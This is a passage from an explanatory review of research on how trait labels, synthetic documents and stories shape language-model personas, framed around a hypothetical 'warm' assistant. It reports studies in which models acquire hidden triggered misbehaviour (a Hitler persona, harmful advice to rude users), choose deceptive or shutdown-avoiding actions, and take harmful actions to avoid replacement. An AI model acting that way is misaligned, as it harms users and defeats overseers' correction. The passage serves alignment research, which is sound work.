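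These findings also conflict with those of Wichers and colleagues, who estimated k at close to 1 for personality traits. They trained on only about 1,700 answers, and their test instruction, "Write a response", differed from the training instruction by a single adjective. Riché and Warncke used far more data in the same kind of set-up and found that suppression by irrelevant prompts grew with dataset size. Either the small dataset or the similarity between the two instructions could explain the conflict.

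Riché and Warncke conclude that conditionalisation of all traits accounts for part of the published benefit of inoculation, but they can't say how much. They still think a specific effect on the named trait is the main cause when the technique works well. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* supports this view. In three models, a strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less. Prompts that named the trait did better than placebos. Some protection also remained when the prompt was present in the test, which conditionalisation alone would not explain.

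### Traits that return under similar prompts

A model that seems to have lost a trait may still show it when given the prompt used in training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes training GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" as the system prompt. When asked their name without a system prompt, seven of the ten trained models answered Hitler at most 1% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. With the training prompt, the rate was close to 100%.

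Similar prompts could also bring the persona back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some of the models but raised the persona's rate to 90% in others. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", produced the persona at substantial rates. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, with the persona returning only under very similar wording. The size of this effect is therefore hard to predict.

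A model can also learn to associate a trait with a topic or situation instead of a label. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to a standard set of questions, but when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were harmful. Similarly, if all the warm answers in a training file are to panicking users, the model could learn to be warm mainly with people who are panicking.

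### What a constant "warm" prefix would do

None of these experiments put the name of a wanted trait before the examples and then measured the trait without the name. The effect of "warm:" is therefore an inference, though a fairly direct one, because a developer who uses this prefix treats a wanted trait the way inoculation prompting treats an unwanted one. A chat model can already be warm on request, so the 950 warm answers would teach it little beyond what it already does after the word "warm". The model could score very well when tested with the prefix but be hardly warmer than before without it.

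Other habits in the 950 answers could also become tied to the prefix. If the answers were unusually honest or concise, the model might be less so in untagged conversations than if it had been trained on them without a prefix.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to delete the prefix from the warm answers, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with their instructions to write warmly. Training then has to move the model all the way from its usual answers to the warm ones. The developer can no longer use the prefix to turn warmth on and off, and any blunt answers in the file become ordinary demonstrations unless they keep a label of their own. Based on the experiment with Spanish and French, labelling only the blunt answers may tie bluntness to its label while leaving warmth as the default. But each language made up half of the data in that experiment, so 50 blunt answers in 1,000 may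 not be enough.

A developer who wants to keep a label on the warm answers can vary its wording. Riché and Warncke's results suggest that this would make warmth more general, which would be welcome here. But the model can still tie a trait to the meaning that the wordings share. Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, with the requests worded in many different ways. The models gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were harmful when the questions came with a similar teaching purpose. Varied wording also gives the developer less precise control over when the trait appears.

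Another option is to include some warm answers without the label, so that the model also trains on untagged conversations. *Don't Inoculate Everything* tests a related method on six pairs of traits, including a habit of self-introduction paired with sycophancy. In the original data, 5% of the examples showed the wanted trait alone. The researchers gave these clean examples a variety of ordinary prompts and repeated them until they made up 25% of the training data. All the other examples had the inoculation prompt. On average, these models kept more of the wanted trait and showed less of the unwanted one than models trained with the inoculation prompt on every example. Repeating the clean examples without varying their prompts gave only part of the gain.

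A single ordinary prompt on the clean examples also helped on average, but varied prompts suppressed the unwanted trait better. For one trait, poetic style, the single prompt did worse than inoculating every example.

This method requires sorting the examples carefully. When the researchers put answers with the unwanted trait among the clean examples, the trait appeared much more in ordinary conversations. The opposite mistake, putting a clean answer under the inoculation prompt, did little harm. The unlabelled examples must also show the wanted trait. In a test where that trait was speaking French, using neutral answers instead left the model speaking hardly more French than before training. For the file of 1,000 answers, this suggests leaving the label off only answers that reviewers are sure are warm.

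Whichever remedy the developer chooses, a test under one prompt can't show whether it worked. The same set of new messages should go to the model in several forms:

- with no prefix and no system prompt
- with ordinary system prompts that were not in the training data
- with "warm:"
- with similar and opposite prefixes, such as "friendly:" and "not warm:"

Riché and Warncke warn that a model can tie a trait to the markers around a system prompt, so testing the model without a system prompt matters even if the training prompts were varied. For labels that score or rank options inside a prompt, Jia and Wu recommend testing with the label moved to a wrong option as well as with it removed.

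If the model is warm with the prefix and not without it, the developer won't know whether the word "warm" left the model too little to learn or whether any fixed prefix would have had the same effect. To distinguish these explanations, Riché and Warncke train a second model on the same data with an irrelevant prefix. This requires another training run, and one control may not be enough because irrelevant prompts differed in their effects.

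## Labels as statements about a character

A developer can also write the label into the training text as a claim, such as "The assistant is warm with anxious people." This describes the trait without giving the model a reply to imitate, so the model becomes warmer only if it applies the claim to later conversations that don't mention it.

### From a sentence to an action

The idea goes back to Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), who in *Taken out of context* trained language models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One description was "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German". None of the training text showed Pangolin answering anything. In the test, the prompt named Pangolin and asked an ordinary question, and the model passed only if it replied in German. Other descriptions were of a chatbot that answers every question incorrectly and one that gives the international calling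 code of a country.

The largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, did not learn to act on the descriptions when each was a single sentence copied 300 times. At most 6% of its answers fitted the descriptions, compared with 2% before training, and Berglund and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the scoring. Accuracy rose to 17% when they had ChatGPT reword each description in 300 ways, including "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". Examples of other chatbots at work did not help without the rewordings.

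Berglund and colleagues do not settle why rewording was necessary. Perhaps a model can predict copies of a sentence by memorising the exact words, whereas hundreds of different sentences have only the fact in common. The order of the name and the description also matters. After training on a sentence that named a person and then the town they had been mayor of, a model was no more likely to give that name when asked for the town's mayor. A document that names the assistant and then describes its warmth may therefore work better than one that mentions warmth first.

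To act on a description, a model has to recall it, apply it to whoever is speaking, and produce the behaviour. Recall was the easiest step, and even the smallest models learned it, but they were worse than the large ones at acting on the descriptions. Applying a description became harder when the prompt mentioned only the company that made the chatbot, because the model then had to combine two documents, and the best accuracy on that test was 9%. Producing the behaviour required little learning because GPT-3 already knew German, so the descriptions only had to link that ability to a name. The same should hold for warmth in a chat model.

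A weak tendency of this kind can grow in later training. Berglund and colleagues then trained a smaller model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to raise the score of its answers. The score rewarded positive film reviews and gave a much larger bonus for writing in German, which the prompt did not mention. Models that had trained on the Pangolin descriptions were soon answering in German 88% of the time, while models without those descriptions never learned to get the bonus.

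In another experiment, two invented news sources gave conflicting descriptions of the same chatbots. The model learned which source was usually right and repeated its account. When that source had been right in three cases out of four, the model did this 92% of the time. The experiment tested only recall, but it suggests that a model may discount a statement about a character if other training text contradicts the source.

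Researchers now apply the idea through synthetic document fine-tuning. They have a model write many varied documents that treat a claim as true, then train another model on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text. *Social Priors* (2026) groups the claims researchers have taught this way into facts about the world, facts about the model's own situation, and accounts of how AI systems behave. A statement that the assistant is warm belongs in the last group.

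### Documents about aligned and misaligned AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of AI systems in general affect how a model behaves as an AI assistant. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of these tokens came from synthetic text about an AI in a high-stakes situation, in forms such as news articles, research papers and film plots. In one set of documents the AI acted as its developers would want, and in the other it took a misaligned action, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown.

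In the test, the model was "an AI assistant" in similar situations and chose between two actions, one of them misaligned. The table shows how often it chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Text about AI in the training data | Situations that the synthetic documents covered | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text only | 45% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
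| Web text plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. The documents about misaligned AIs seem to have had little effect, but this depended on when the model saw them. When Tice and colleagues added them only in a final training stage of 1 billion tokens, half of it synthetic, the model chose the misaligned action 73.5% of the time in the situations the documents covered.

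All the models then went through the same post-training, with SFT and DPO. With system prompt instructions to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with no added documents chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model with aligned documents did so 9% of the time. Adding the aligned documents only in the last stage gave the same 9% with about a tenth as much synthetic text. However, Minder and colleagues found that their first-person reflections worked better from the start of pretraining than in midtraining alone, a stage late in pretraining, or just after it, in which developers add selected documents.

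The effects of negative documents were less predictable. The model trained on documents about misaligned AIs throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 21% of the time after post-training, less often than the model with no added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But the model trained on these documents only at the end chose the misaligned action 43% of the time.

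Personality traits changed much less. On a multiple-choice personality test, the base models hardly differed in the Big Five. The aligned documents lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the effect on such traits. A large and lasting change in one kind of choice can therefore leave the rest of a personality almost unchanged. Documents about warmth or extraversion might still change those traits, since the documents tested here were about deception and power.

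Tice and colleagues found that long stories with an admirable AI in them, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, worked much less well than short documents about what an AI did and why. This may be because most of a story's tokens go to plot and scenery. But the short documents also resembled the test questions more closely, so the experiment can't show which difference was responsible.

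### The same documents in a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs, another on 230,000 about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither set. Each set had about 340 million tokens. All three copies then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, without any safety training.

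On the multiple-choice questions of Tice and colleagues, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. But on five of seven chat tests, the copy trained on aligned documents scored about the same as the one trained on misaligned documents. It did better on a test of whether a model would use blackmail, and worse on a test of concern for human well-being. On tasks where the model could act through tools, the three copies did not differ significantly on average.

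Training with either set of documents gave chat scores at least as good as training with neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making alignment a more prominent topic, however the AI in them behaved. If so, a document that describes a cold assistant could make warmth a more prominent topic without making the model colder.

The amount of text probably does not explain the difference between the two studies, because Tice and colleagues found their late effects with 500 million synthetic tokens. The two studies agree about multiple-choice questions, and Tice and colleagues did not run chat tests like OpenAI's. OpenAI's much heavier reasoning training could also have overwritten the effect. Its researchers tried only fictional scenarios and remain hopeful about other kinds of documents. For a developer of warm models, the result is mainly a warning not to rely on multiple-choice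 tests that resemble the documents.

### Statements that a model makes about itself

A model can also train on first-person claims about itself. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, used ratings in a values survey as these claims. They wrote 594 statements expressing ten basic human values, such as achievement, security and benevolence, and turned them into 16,000 survey questions. Each question asked the model to rate, from 1 to 6, how much a statement motivated its actions.

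For each of ten values, the researchers trained a model to rate every statement of that value 1 and to keep its original ratings for the other nine. Each training answer was a single digit. On statements held back from training, ratings for the chosen value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, and ratings for the others changed by 0.2 to 0.6.

Nie and colleagues then gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. GPT-4o had marked which value was at stake in each post and which verdict would show less concern for it. The three models' verdicts moved toward that verdict by averages of 5.1%, 10.6% and 18.5%, on a scale that gives half credit for a shift to the remaining verdict. DPO on pairs of statements for and against each value produced average shifts between −3.6% and 1.1%.

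Conformity was an exception. The ratings fell, but the verdicts moved slightly the wrong way in all three models, which shows that questionnaire answers and conduct can differ. Most of the conformity statements were about following rules or holding back. When the researchers rewrote them to describe actions, the shift became positive in every model, at 2.0% to 3.6%. The reverse rewriting weakened the effect for three other values. This suggests describing what a warm assistant does, such as reassuring someone who is panicking, rather than what it refrains from doing.

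Training a model to rate a value 6 had a much weaker effect than training it to rate the value 1. The models already rated most values highly, which left little room for an increase. The same limit could apply to a chat model that already describes itself as warm.

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used six beliefs about the self from the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. GPT-4o wrote short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, as someone with each belief would. For each belief, the researchers trained a separate copy of a model on about 343 reactions. At most 1.2% of the reactions contained words that named the belief, so the label appeared almost only in the prompt given to GPT-4o.

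The trained models then answered a questionnaire, written by clinicians, on topics that the training questions had not covered, such as general views of oneself, ways of coping and explanations of events. Each question had six possible answers, one per belief. Ten models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters chose the answer matching the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training.

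Some behaviour also changed. In a follow-up with three smaller models, the "incapable" versions had as much factual knowledge as the "capable" ones, but on questions that both could answer correctly they chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. Copies trained on "worthless" were less likely to state a need of their own, but the "unlovable" copies showed no clear pattern of behaviour. The questionnaire effect was weaker in other roles, keeping 44% to 88% of its size with an ordinary assistant prompt or no prompt.

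In one model, the average shift was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when the training text presented them as the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. The order was the same in two other models. This suggests that, in the file with 950 warm answers and 50 blunt ones, attributing the blunt answers to another character would weaken their effect on the assistant but not remove it.

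### Descriptions compared with demonstrations

Training data can describe the assistant as warm or demonstrate warmth through example answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, compared the two approaches for a similar trait, compassion towards animals. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 2,500 documents, such as institutional reports, that linked compassion with good results and with being a helpful, harmless and honest AI. They trained another copy on roughly 2,500 compassionate answers to users' questions. Another model then judged how far each copy's answers to 26 test questions considered animals' interests.

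| Further training on ordinary chat data | Trained on documents | Trained on compassionate answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The comparison favours the documents because they supplied 5.12 million tokens of training text, about 27 times the 0.19 million supplied by the answers. The answer total was low because the answers were short and the loss left out the users' questions. Brazilek and Tidmarsh therefore describe this as a comparison of two training procedures, not of descriptions and demonstrations alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and judged the answers, which may also have helped the document-trained copy.

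Ordinary chat training removed the lead, partly because the copy trained on answers improved, even though the extra training had nothing to do with animals. The test may therefore partly measure skill at answering questions. In a separate experiment, documents that linked compassion to AI systems worked better than documents that praised concern for animals without mentioning AI. This supports naming the assistant in the text, since general praise of warmth doesn't specify who is warm.

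The most direct evidence on positive traits in a large commercial model comes from Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026). The researchers wrote a short list of traits for Gemini 3 Flash. They trained the model on documents, such as blog posts and emails, that described Gemini as having these traits, then on chats in which Gemini showed them. Documents were much better than chats at teaching the model to list the traits when asked about important values. But the early models trained on documents didn't reliably show the traits in conversation, even though they could list them.

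Training on chats improved results on all four behavioural tests, and training on documents improved results on most of them, often adding to the effect of the chats. Documents were harder to get right. Google DeepMind worked on them for weeks without a good result, and its attempts often severely reduced the model's general ability. Starting from a model that had not yet learned to chat seemed to help, as did describing the traits more fully and explaining when one should give way to another.

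Demonstrations have a different weakness because the model also learns their accidental features. In one early dataset, many answers asked the user to clarify an unclear request. Each was reasonable on its own, but the trained model asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" In another dataset, too many answers opened by validating the user's feelings. A set of warm answers could easily have this fault, and the model might learn the opening instead of the trait. Documents about warmth contain fewer phrases that the model could copy into its answers, so the risk is lower.

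Descriptions can also determine what a model learns from ambiguous demonstrations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on identical chats expressing preferences between cheeses. Before that, they trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Similarly, training on documents that attribute warm answers to concern for the user, rather than a wish to please, might reduce the sycophancy that comes with such answers.

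Li and colleagues also combined documents and demonstrations to stop models from taking harmful actions to avoid being replaced. The combination reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Demonstrations with written reasoning but no documents reduced it only to 48% and 14%. With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations for a similar result, although in one model a large enough set of demonstrations with reasoning worked as well.

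The amounts of text vary enormously between studies:

| Work | Descriptions | Demonstrations of the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 0.5 to 5.5 billion tokens | None beyond general post-training |
| OpenAI | 340 million tokens | None |
| Li and colleagues | 41 million tokens | 1,250 to 80,000 chats |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 5.12 million tokens | 0.19 million tokens, in a separate model |
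| Wu and colleagues | None | About 343 short replies per belief |

A few hundred short replies were enough to change how a model answered a questionnaire about itself, while descriptions have usually required millions of tokens. The models, traits and tests all differ, so these figures don't show how much description would have the same effect as a given number of replies.

### When descriptions and demonstrations conflict

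In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) measured how easily demonstrations override descriptions. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. The researchers first trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fair-allocation charter. They then added 8,192 demonstrations in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

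Replacing 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with ones that followed price, contrary to the charter, reduced this to 13%. In chat, the model's answers about the charter were still accurate and endorsed it about as often as before, so a developer who asked the model about its values would not have noticed the change.

Descriptions were also a weak substitute for missing demonstrations. In another test, the documents covered seven rules, but the demonstrations covered only five of them. On the other two rules, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gains shrank when the researchers removed all examples of those two rules from the documents and left only general descriptions. Much of the benefit of descriptions may therefore come from the examples in them. The documents Tice and colleagues used were full of such examples.

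Other results are more encouraging. Baines and colleagues note that Kutasov and colleagues improved behaviour in unfamiliar tasks using documents about Claude's constitution, and that the improvement could survive later reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues ran most of their own conditions only once, and they acknowledge that leading companies may have better methods than the public ones they tested.

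A developer who trains a model on documents about a warm assistant should therefore also check the chats that come later in training. The 50 blunt answers make up 5% of the invented file, more than the share that reversed the model's choices in the charter experiment. They would probably have less effect here, because the other 950 answers clearly show warmth, whereas the remaining demonstrations in that experiment fitted either motive. If most of the chats were neutral instead, a few blunt ones could outweigh many documents that call the assistant warm.

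## Which characters the assistant takes traits from

A label in a training document may describe someone other than the assistant, such as a human character in a story. That label's effect on the assistant depends on how closely the model connects the assistant with the other characters it can write.

### The persona selection model

According to the persona selection model, a theory Anthropic published in February 2026, post-training refines one of the many personas that a model learned in pretraining. In Anthropic's more formal version, pretraining leaves the model with a range of hypotheses about what the assistant is like: it might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example is evidence, so training on the answer y to the message x strengthens the hypotheses that predict y and weakens those that predict the opposite. To predict the effect of an example, a developer should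 ask what sort of character would say y in response to x.

In its strictest form, this is Bayes' rule:

P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(persona) · P(y | x, persona)

Anthropic thinks the strict form is probably too strong, but it makes the prediction for labelled data easy to see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant could be a kind adviser, a flatterer or a blunt expert. The adviser would give a typical warm answer with probability 0.6, the flatterer with probability 0.9 and the expert with probability 0.1. For an answer that warmly tells users they are wrong, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.05 and 0.1 respectively.

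| Training so far | Kind adviser | Flatterer | Blunt expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| One typical warm answer | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| Two typical warm answers | 46% | 52% | 1% |
| Two typical warm answers and one warm correction | 89% | 10% | Under 1% |

As the model trains on warm answers, the blunt expert quickly becomes unlikely, and the flatterer becomes more likely than the kind adviser because a flatterer is even more likely to write warm answers. A single answer that warmly corrects the user reverses that order. On this theory, the model learns from everything the answers suggest about the person who would write them, so labelling them "warm" doesn't determine what it learns.

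The theory also offers another explanation of inoculation prompting. If the prompt says "Reply warmly", even a blunt expert who follows instructions would answer warmly, so a warm answer is weak evidence of a warm persona. The account based on how much the model has left to learn predicts the same result for a different reason.

In Anthropic's best examples, a model trained on a narrow habit took on a whole character. One model trained on outdated bird names answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states. Another was trained to answer like the good Terminator from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like the evil Terminator from that film.

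Anthropic does not claim that the assistant is a single persona in every context, and it leaves open how much of a model's behaviour personas explain.

### A test with invented characters

One commenter on Anthropic's article objected that the theory could also have explained the opposite results. Most people who write insecure code are untrained and well-meaning, the commenter argued, so the theory would also have seemed right if training on insecure code had left models harmless. One of the article's authors replied that the code added vulnerabilities for no apparent reason, which suggests malice or sarcasm more than good intentions. The commenter was not persuaded, but admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away, and asked for surprising predictions made in advance.

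As an experiment, another commenter had suggested teaching a model about an assistant called John, who likes football, Renaissance art and going to the beach, and then training the model to like the beach. The model should then become more likely to say that it likes football and Renaissance art.

*Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar test with three invented characters. One of them, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. The researchers trained two open models on 1,000 documents about each character, mixed with ordinary web text, and then on 1,000 answers that showed only one of the character's two behaviours.

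The second behaviour never appeared after training on the documents alone, and training on the answers alone did not produce it either. After training on both, it appeared in 23% to 93% of responses to questions about it, depending on the character and the model. One model trained only to explain science like a rubber duck produced responses urging users to let their friendships lapse.

Training on a similar behaviour that wasn't in the documents had much less effect. The character Quanquer is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. When the researchers trained one of the models on an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, it expressed the wish to conquer humanity in 10% of answers. When they trained it on an interest in artificial intelligence, it never expressed that wish.

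Persona selection predicts these results, but a follow-up fits the theory less well. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. After training on the rubber-duck style, the model recommended whisky in 64% of answers, although the documents never linked whisky with that style. The documents may have created a chain of links between behaviours, regardless of which character showed them.

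Such links are a risk because a developer can't see them at first. If earlier documents describe a character who is warm and dishonest, the assistant might become dishonest only when the developer trains it to be warm.

### Stories about human characters

In *Story Imprinting* (2026), training on stories alone changed the assistant, even though every character in them was human. To make each story, a language model wrote a dialogue between two people and then added narration. Each training example was a user's request for a story, followed by a story of 500 to 1,000 words. The request did not mention the trait under study. The researchers then tested the trained model in ordinary conversations unrelated to stories.

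In the first experiment's stories, one character asked another for advice. In some stories, the character asking suddenly became insulting, and the adviser stayed friendly but started to give subtly harmful advice. In the rest, both characters stayed polite and the advice stayed good. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on three sets of 6,000 stories, with harmful advice in 0, 100 and 2,000 of the stories respectively.

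Another model then played the user in 12 new situations, in areas such as medicine, finance and home safety. After training on the set with 100 harmful-advice stories, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. In one conversation about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, the assistant gave safe advice until the user became rude, then recommended bypassing the breaker. With rude users, the rate of harmful advice was 0.3% before training and 0.9% after training on the set with no harmful-advice stories. It was higher after the set with 2,000 such stories than after the set with 100.

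So 1.7% of the stories were enough to teach the trait. However, the other 5,900 stories did not contradict it, because nobody in them insulted the helper. The invented file is different because its warm and blunt answers could be replies to similar messages.

A second model, Kimi-K2.6, showed the same pattern but sometimes gave rude users harmful advice even without the harmful-advice stories. In the conversations the researchers checked, it seemed to treat the insult as a rejection of its safe advice and reversed that advice to please the user. This raised the possibility that the stories had only made GPT-4.1 more sycophantic, so the researchers also tested GPT-4.1 with fixed user messages and got similar results.

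### Preferences learned from body language

The second experiment is closer to a trait label, because only the narration showed the helper's attitude. The helpers gave good advice both on spreadsheets and to people going through difficult times. In one set of 4,000 stories, their body language suggested that they liked the spreadsheets and disliked the emotional support. For instance, one helper's hands went straight to the keyboard when a spreadsheet was mentioned. A second set reversed these attitudes, and a third had neutral narration. Two other models checked the stories so that the researchers could remove any that stated a preference outright.

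The researchers then gave Kimi-K2.6 pairs of tasks and asked it to choose one from each pair. The stories did not cover some kinds of pair, such as a logic puzzle and a request for comforting books or films.

| Narration in the training stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic over comforting media |
|---|---|---|
| No training on stories | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral | 43% | 36% |
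| Helper seems to like spreadsheets and dislike emotional support | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets and like emotional support | 16% | 32% |

The model turned descriptions of hands and posture into a stated preference, though no character in the stories had stated one. Compared with neutral narration, the liking for spreadsheets carried over strongly to logic puzzles, but the dislike hardly did. Similar tests with GPT-4.1, and with Latin and botany as the two subjects, also worked.

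The last set of stories is relevant to warmth because its characters seem to enjoy comforting others. The model trained on these stories chose emotional support 84% of the time, compared with 57% after neutral narration. These percentages measure the model's choice between tasks, and the experiment did not measure whether its answers to distressed users became warmer.

### Characters who resemble the assistant

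To find out which characters influence the assistant most, the researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 stories about either helpful, polite characters or dismissive ones. In half of the stories about each type, the characters had a habit when told not to do something. The helpful ones started talking about bees, and the dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also trained models with the two habits swapped, in case one was easier to learn.

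When users told the trained assistant not to do something, it showed the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10% of the time. The helpful characters also had more influence than sarcastic helpers, helpers who secretly gave bad advice, and polite characters who were more like equals. The gap was smallest when the other characters were polite people asking for help, at about 30% for the helpful characters and about 20% for the people asking. The researchers call the helpful characters' greater influence the affinity effect.

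The model had learned both habits, but when a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it mostly showed the dismissive characters' habit instead. The researchers found largely the same pattern in a base model, so the effect does not depend on post-training. In another test, they used prompts to make the assistant more and more like a character who was sarcastic, wrote in lists and ended replies in French, and that character's habit tended to appear more often as the resemblance grew.

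The resemblance can also involve features that people are unlikely to check. In a set of 7,216 stories, the researchers changed only the university named on helpers' clothing, cups and diplomas. GPT-4.1 picked up the habits of helpers from elite universities such as Yale 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for helpers from less prestigious ones.

Beliefs spread in a similar way. When the elite characters argued for putting future generations first and the others argued for people alive today, the model favoured future generations in 54.8% of its free-form answers. The share was 21.1% when the characters swapped positions and 27.5% when the researchers assigned universities at random. The assistant may take after the elite characters because it has more in common with them, such as expert knowledge of many subjects. Another possibility is that representing the assistant as this kind of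 person helped the model during post-training.

For the invented file, attributing the 50 blunt answers to another character would probably keep the assistant from picking up the bluntness only if that character was very unlike it. A competent, knowledgeable but blunt adviser would be too similar to the assistant. For the same reason, a story about a warm person would probably influence the assistant more if that person was also a helpful expert.

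### The dispute over persona selection

*Story Imprinting* gives two reasons why its results are in tension with the persona selection model. First, a story about human characters is not direct evidence of the assistant's persona. Writing a story about a vengeful adviser, for example, shows only that the assistant writes stories on request. Second, a habit such as mentioning bees when told not to do something is arbitrary, so the pretraining data is unlikely to contain a persona with that habit.

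The researchers' explanation is based on the model's internal state. In the stories, the bees appear when the model is in a certain state, just after a helpful character has heard the word "don't". If a chat with a user produces a similar enough state, the same behaviour follows. The similarity depends heavily on the character's earlier conduct and seems to depend less on whether the character is human. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs did not influence the assistant significantly more than stories about people.

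That last result seems to count against Anthropic's advice to add stories about admirable AIs to the training data because the assistant knows it is an AI. But the result is preliminary, and Anthropic also says the assistant draws on human personas. Anthropic does not appear to have replied to *Story Imprinting*.

The two accounts may be more similar than they seem. The stories could have changed what the model expects of helpful characters in general, including the assistant. Training would then change the personas themselves as well as the choice between them. The original theory mainly describes the choice, although it allows that post-training can refine the assistant.

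It is less clear why these stories worked alone when the documents of Hahm and colleagues did not. The affinity effect could be one reason, since Ducky and Quanquer are much less like the assistant than a polite human adviser is. Another could be that Hahm and colleagues mixed their documents with web text. In *Story Imprinting*, simple triggered habits survived mixing with ordinary chats, but the base model picked up much less when the researchers mixed the stories with pretraining-like text.

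### A persona built during pretraining

If the assistant takes its traits from personas that already exist, a developer could create a suitable one in advance. Minder and colleagues tried this with their first-person reflections. They wrote a constitution, and a language model used it to write reflections on about 10% of the pretraining documents. These were all the documents a classifier rated as harmful, plus a random sample of harmless ones with the same total length. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

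They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Some models saw the reflections throughout pretraining and some only in midtraining. Both groups trained on the same tokens, so the difference between them comes from timing. All models then went through the same post-training.

The larger models with early reflections followed the constitution best and also did better on moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. In one dilemma, an AI finds fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them or hide them so that patients keep getting the drug. The models with early reflections ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while all the others put learning and creativity first. Late reflections had little effect on these results but were enough to make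 models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers.

The advantage of early reflections over late ones grew with scale. On the moral dilemmas, it was about 4 percentage points for the smaller models and 19 for the larger ones. On the harder questions about the constitution, it rose from about 7 points to 14. The larger models differed from the smaller ones in both size and amount of training text, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

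### Persona binding

The reflections had their full effect only when post-training connected the assistant to the persona in them. Minder and colleagues call this connection persona binding. They post-trained the model on 300,000 conversations, with answers that were written under the same constitution and contained similar first-person reflections. When they used the original answers to the same user messages instead, early reflections no longer gave an advantage on the moral dilemmas.

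Using the same special assistant token in pretraining and post-training made little difference. By analogy, a developer who puts the tag "warm" on both documents and chats should not expect the tag to connect them. The chat answers need to sound like the persona in the documents.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the assistant could express a value that appeared only in its pretraining data. The answers in their post-training data cited articles of the constitution by number. For each of five articles, they removed every conversation that cited it and repeated the post-training. The model with early reflections still cited the removed article at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the model without reflections never did. Citing an article is easier than acting on it, but the model could have learned of these articles only from the reflections.

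Later training on 60,000 chemistry examples made all the models follow the constitution less well and do worse on the dilemmas, though those with early reflections still did better than the others. Adding 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training reversed most of the decline.

### Who speaks, and in what context

Minder and colleagues tried several other kinds of reflection with the smaller model. When they wrote the reflections in the third person, the model followed the constitution barely better than a model without reflections. Neutral summaries of the documents did no better. Both made the model slightly more resistant to jailbreaks.

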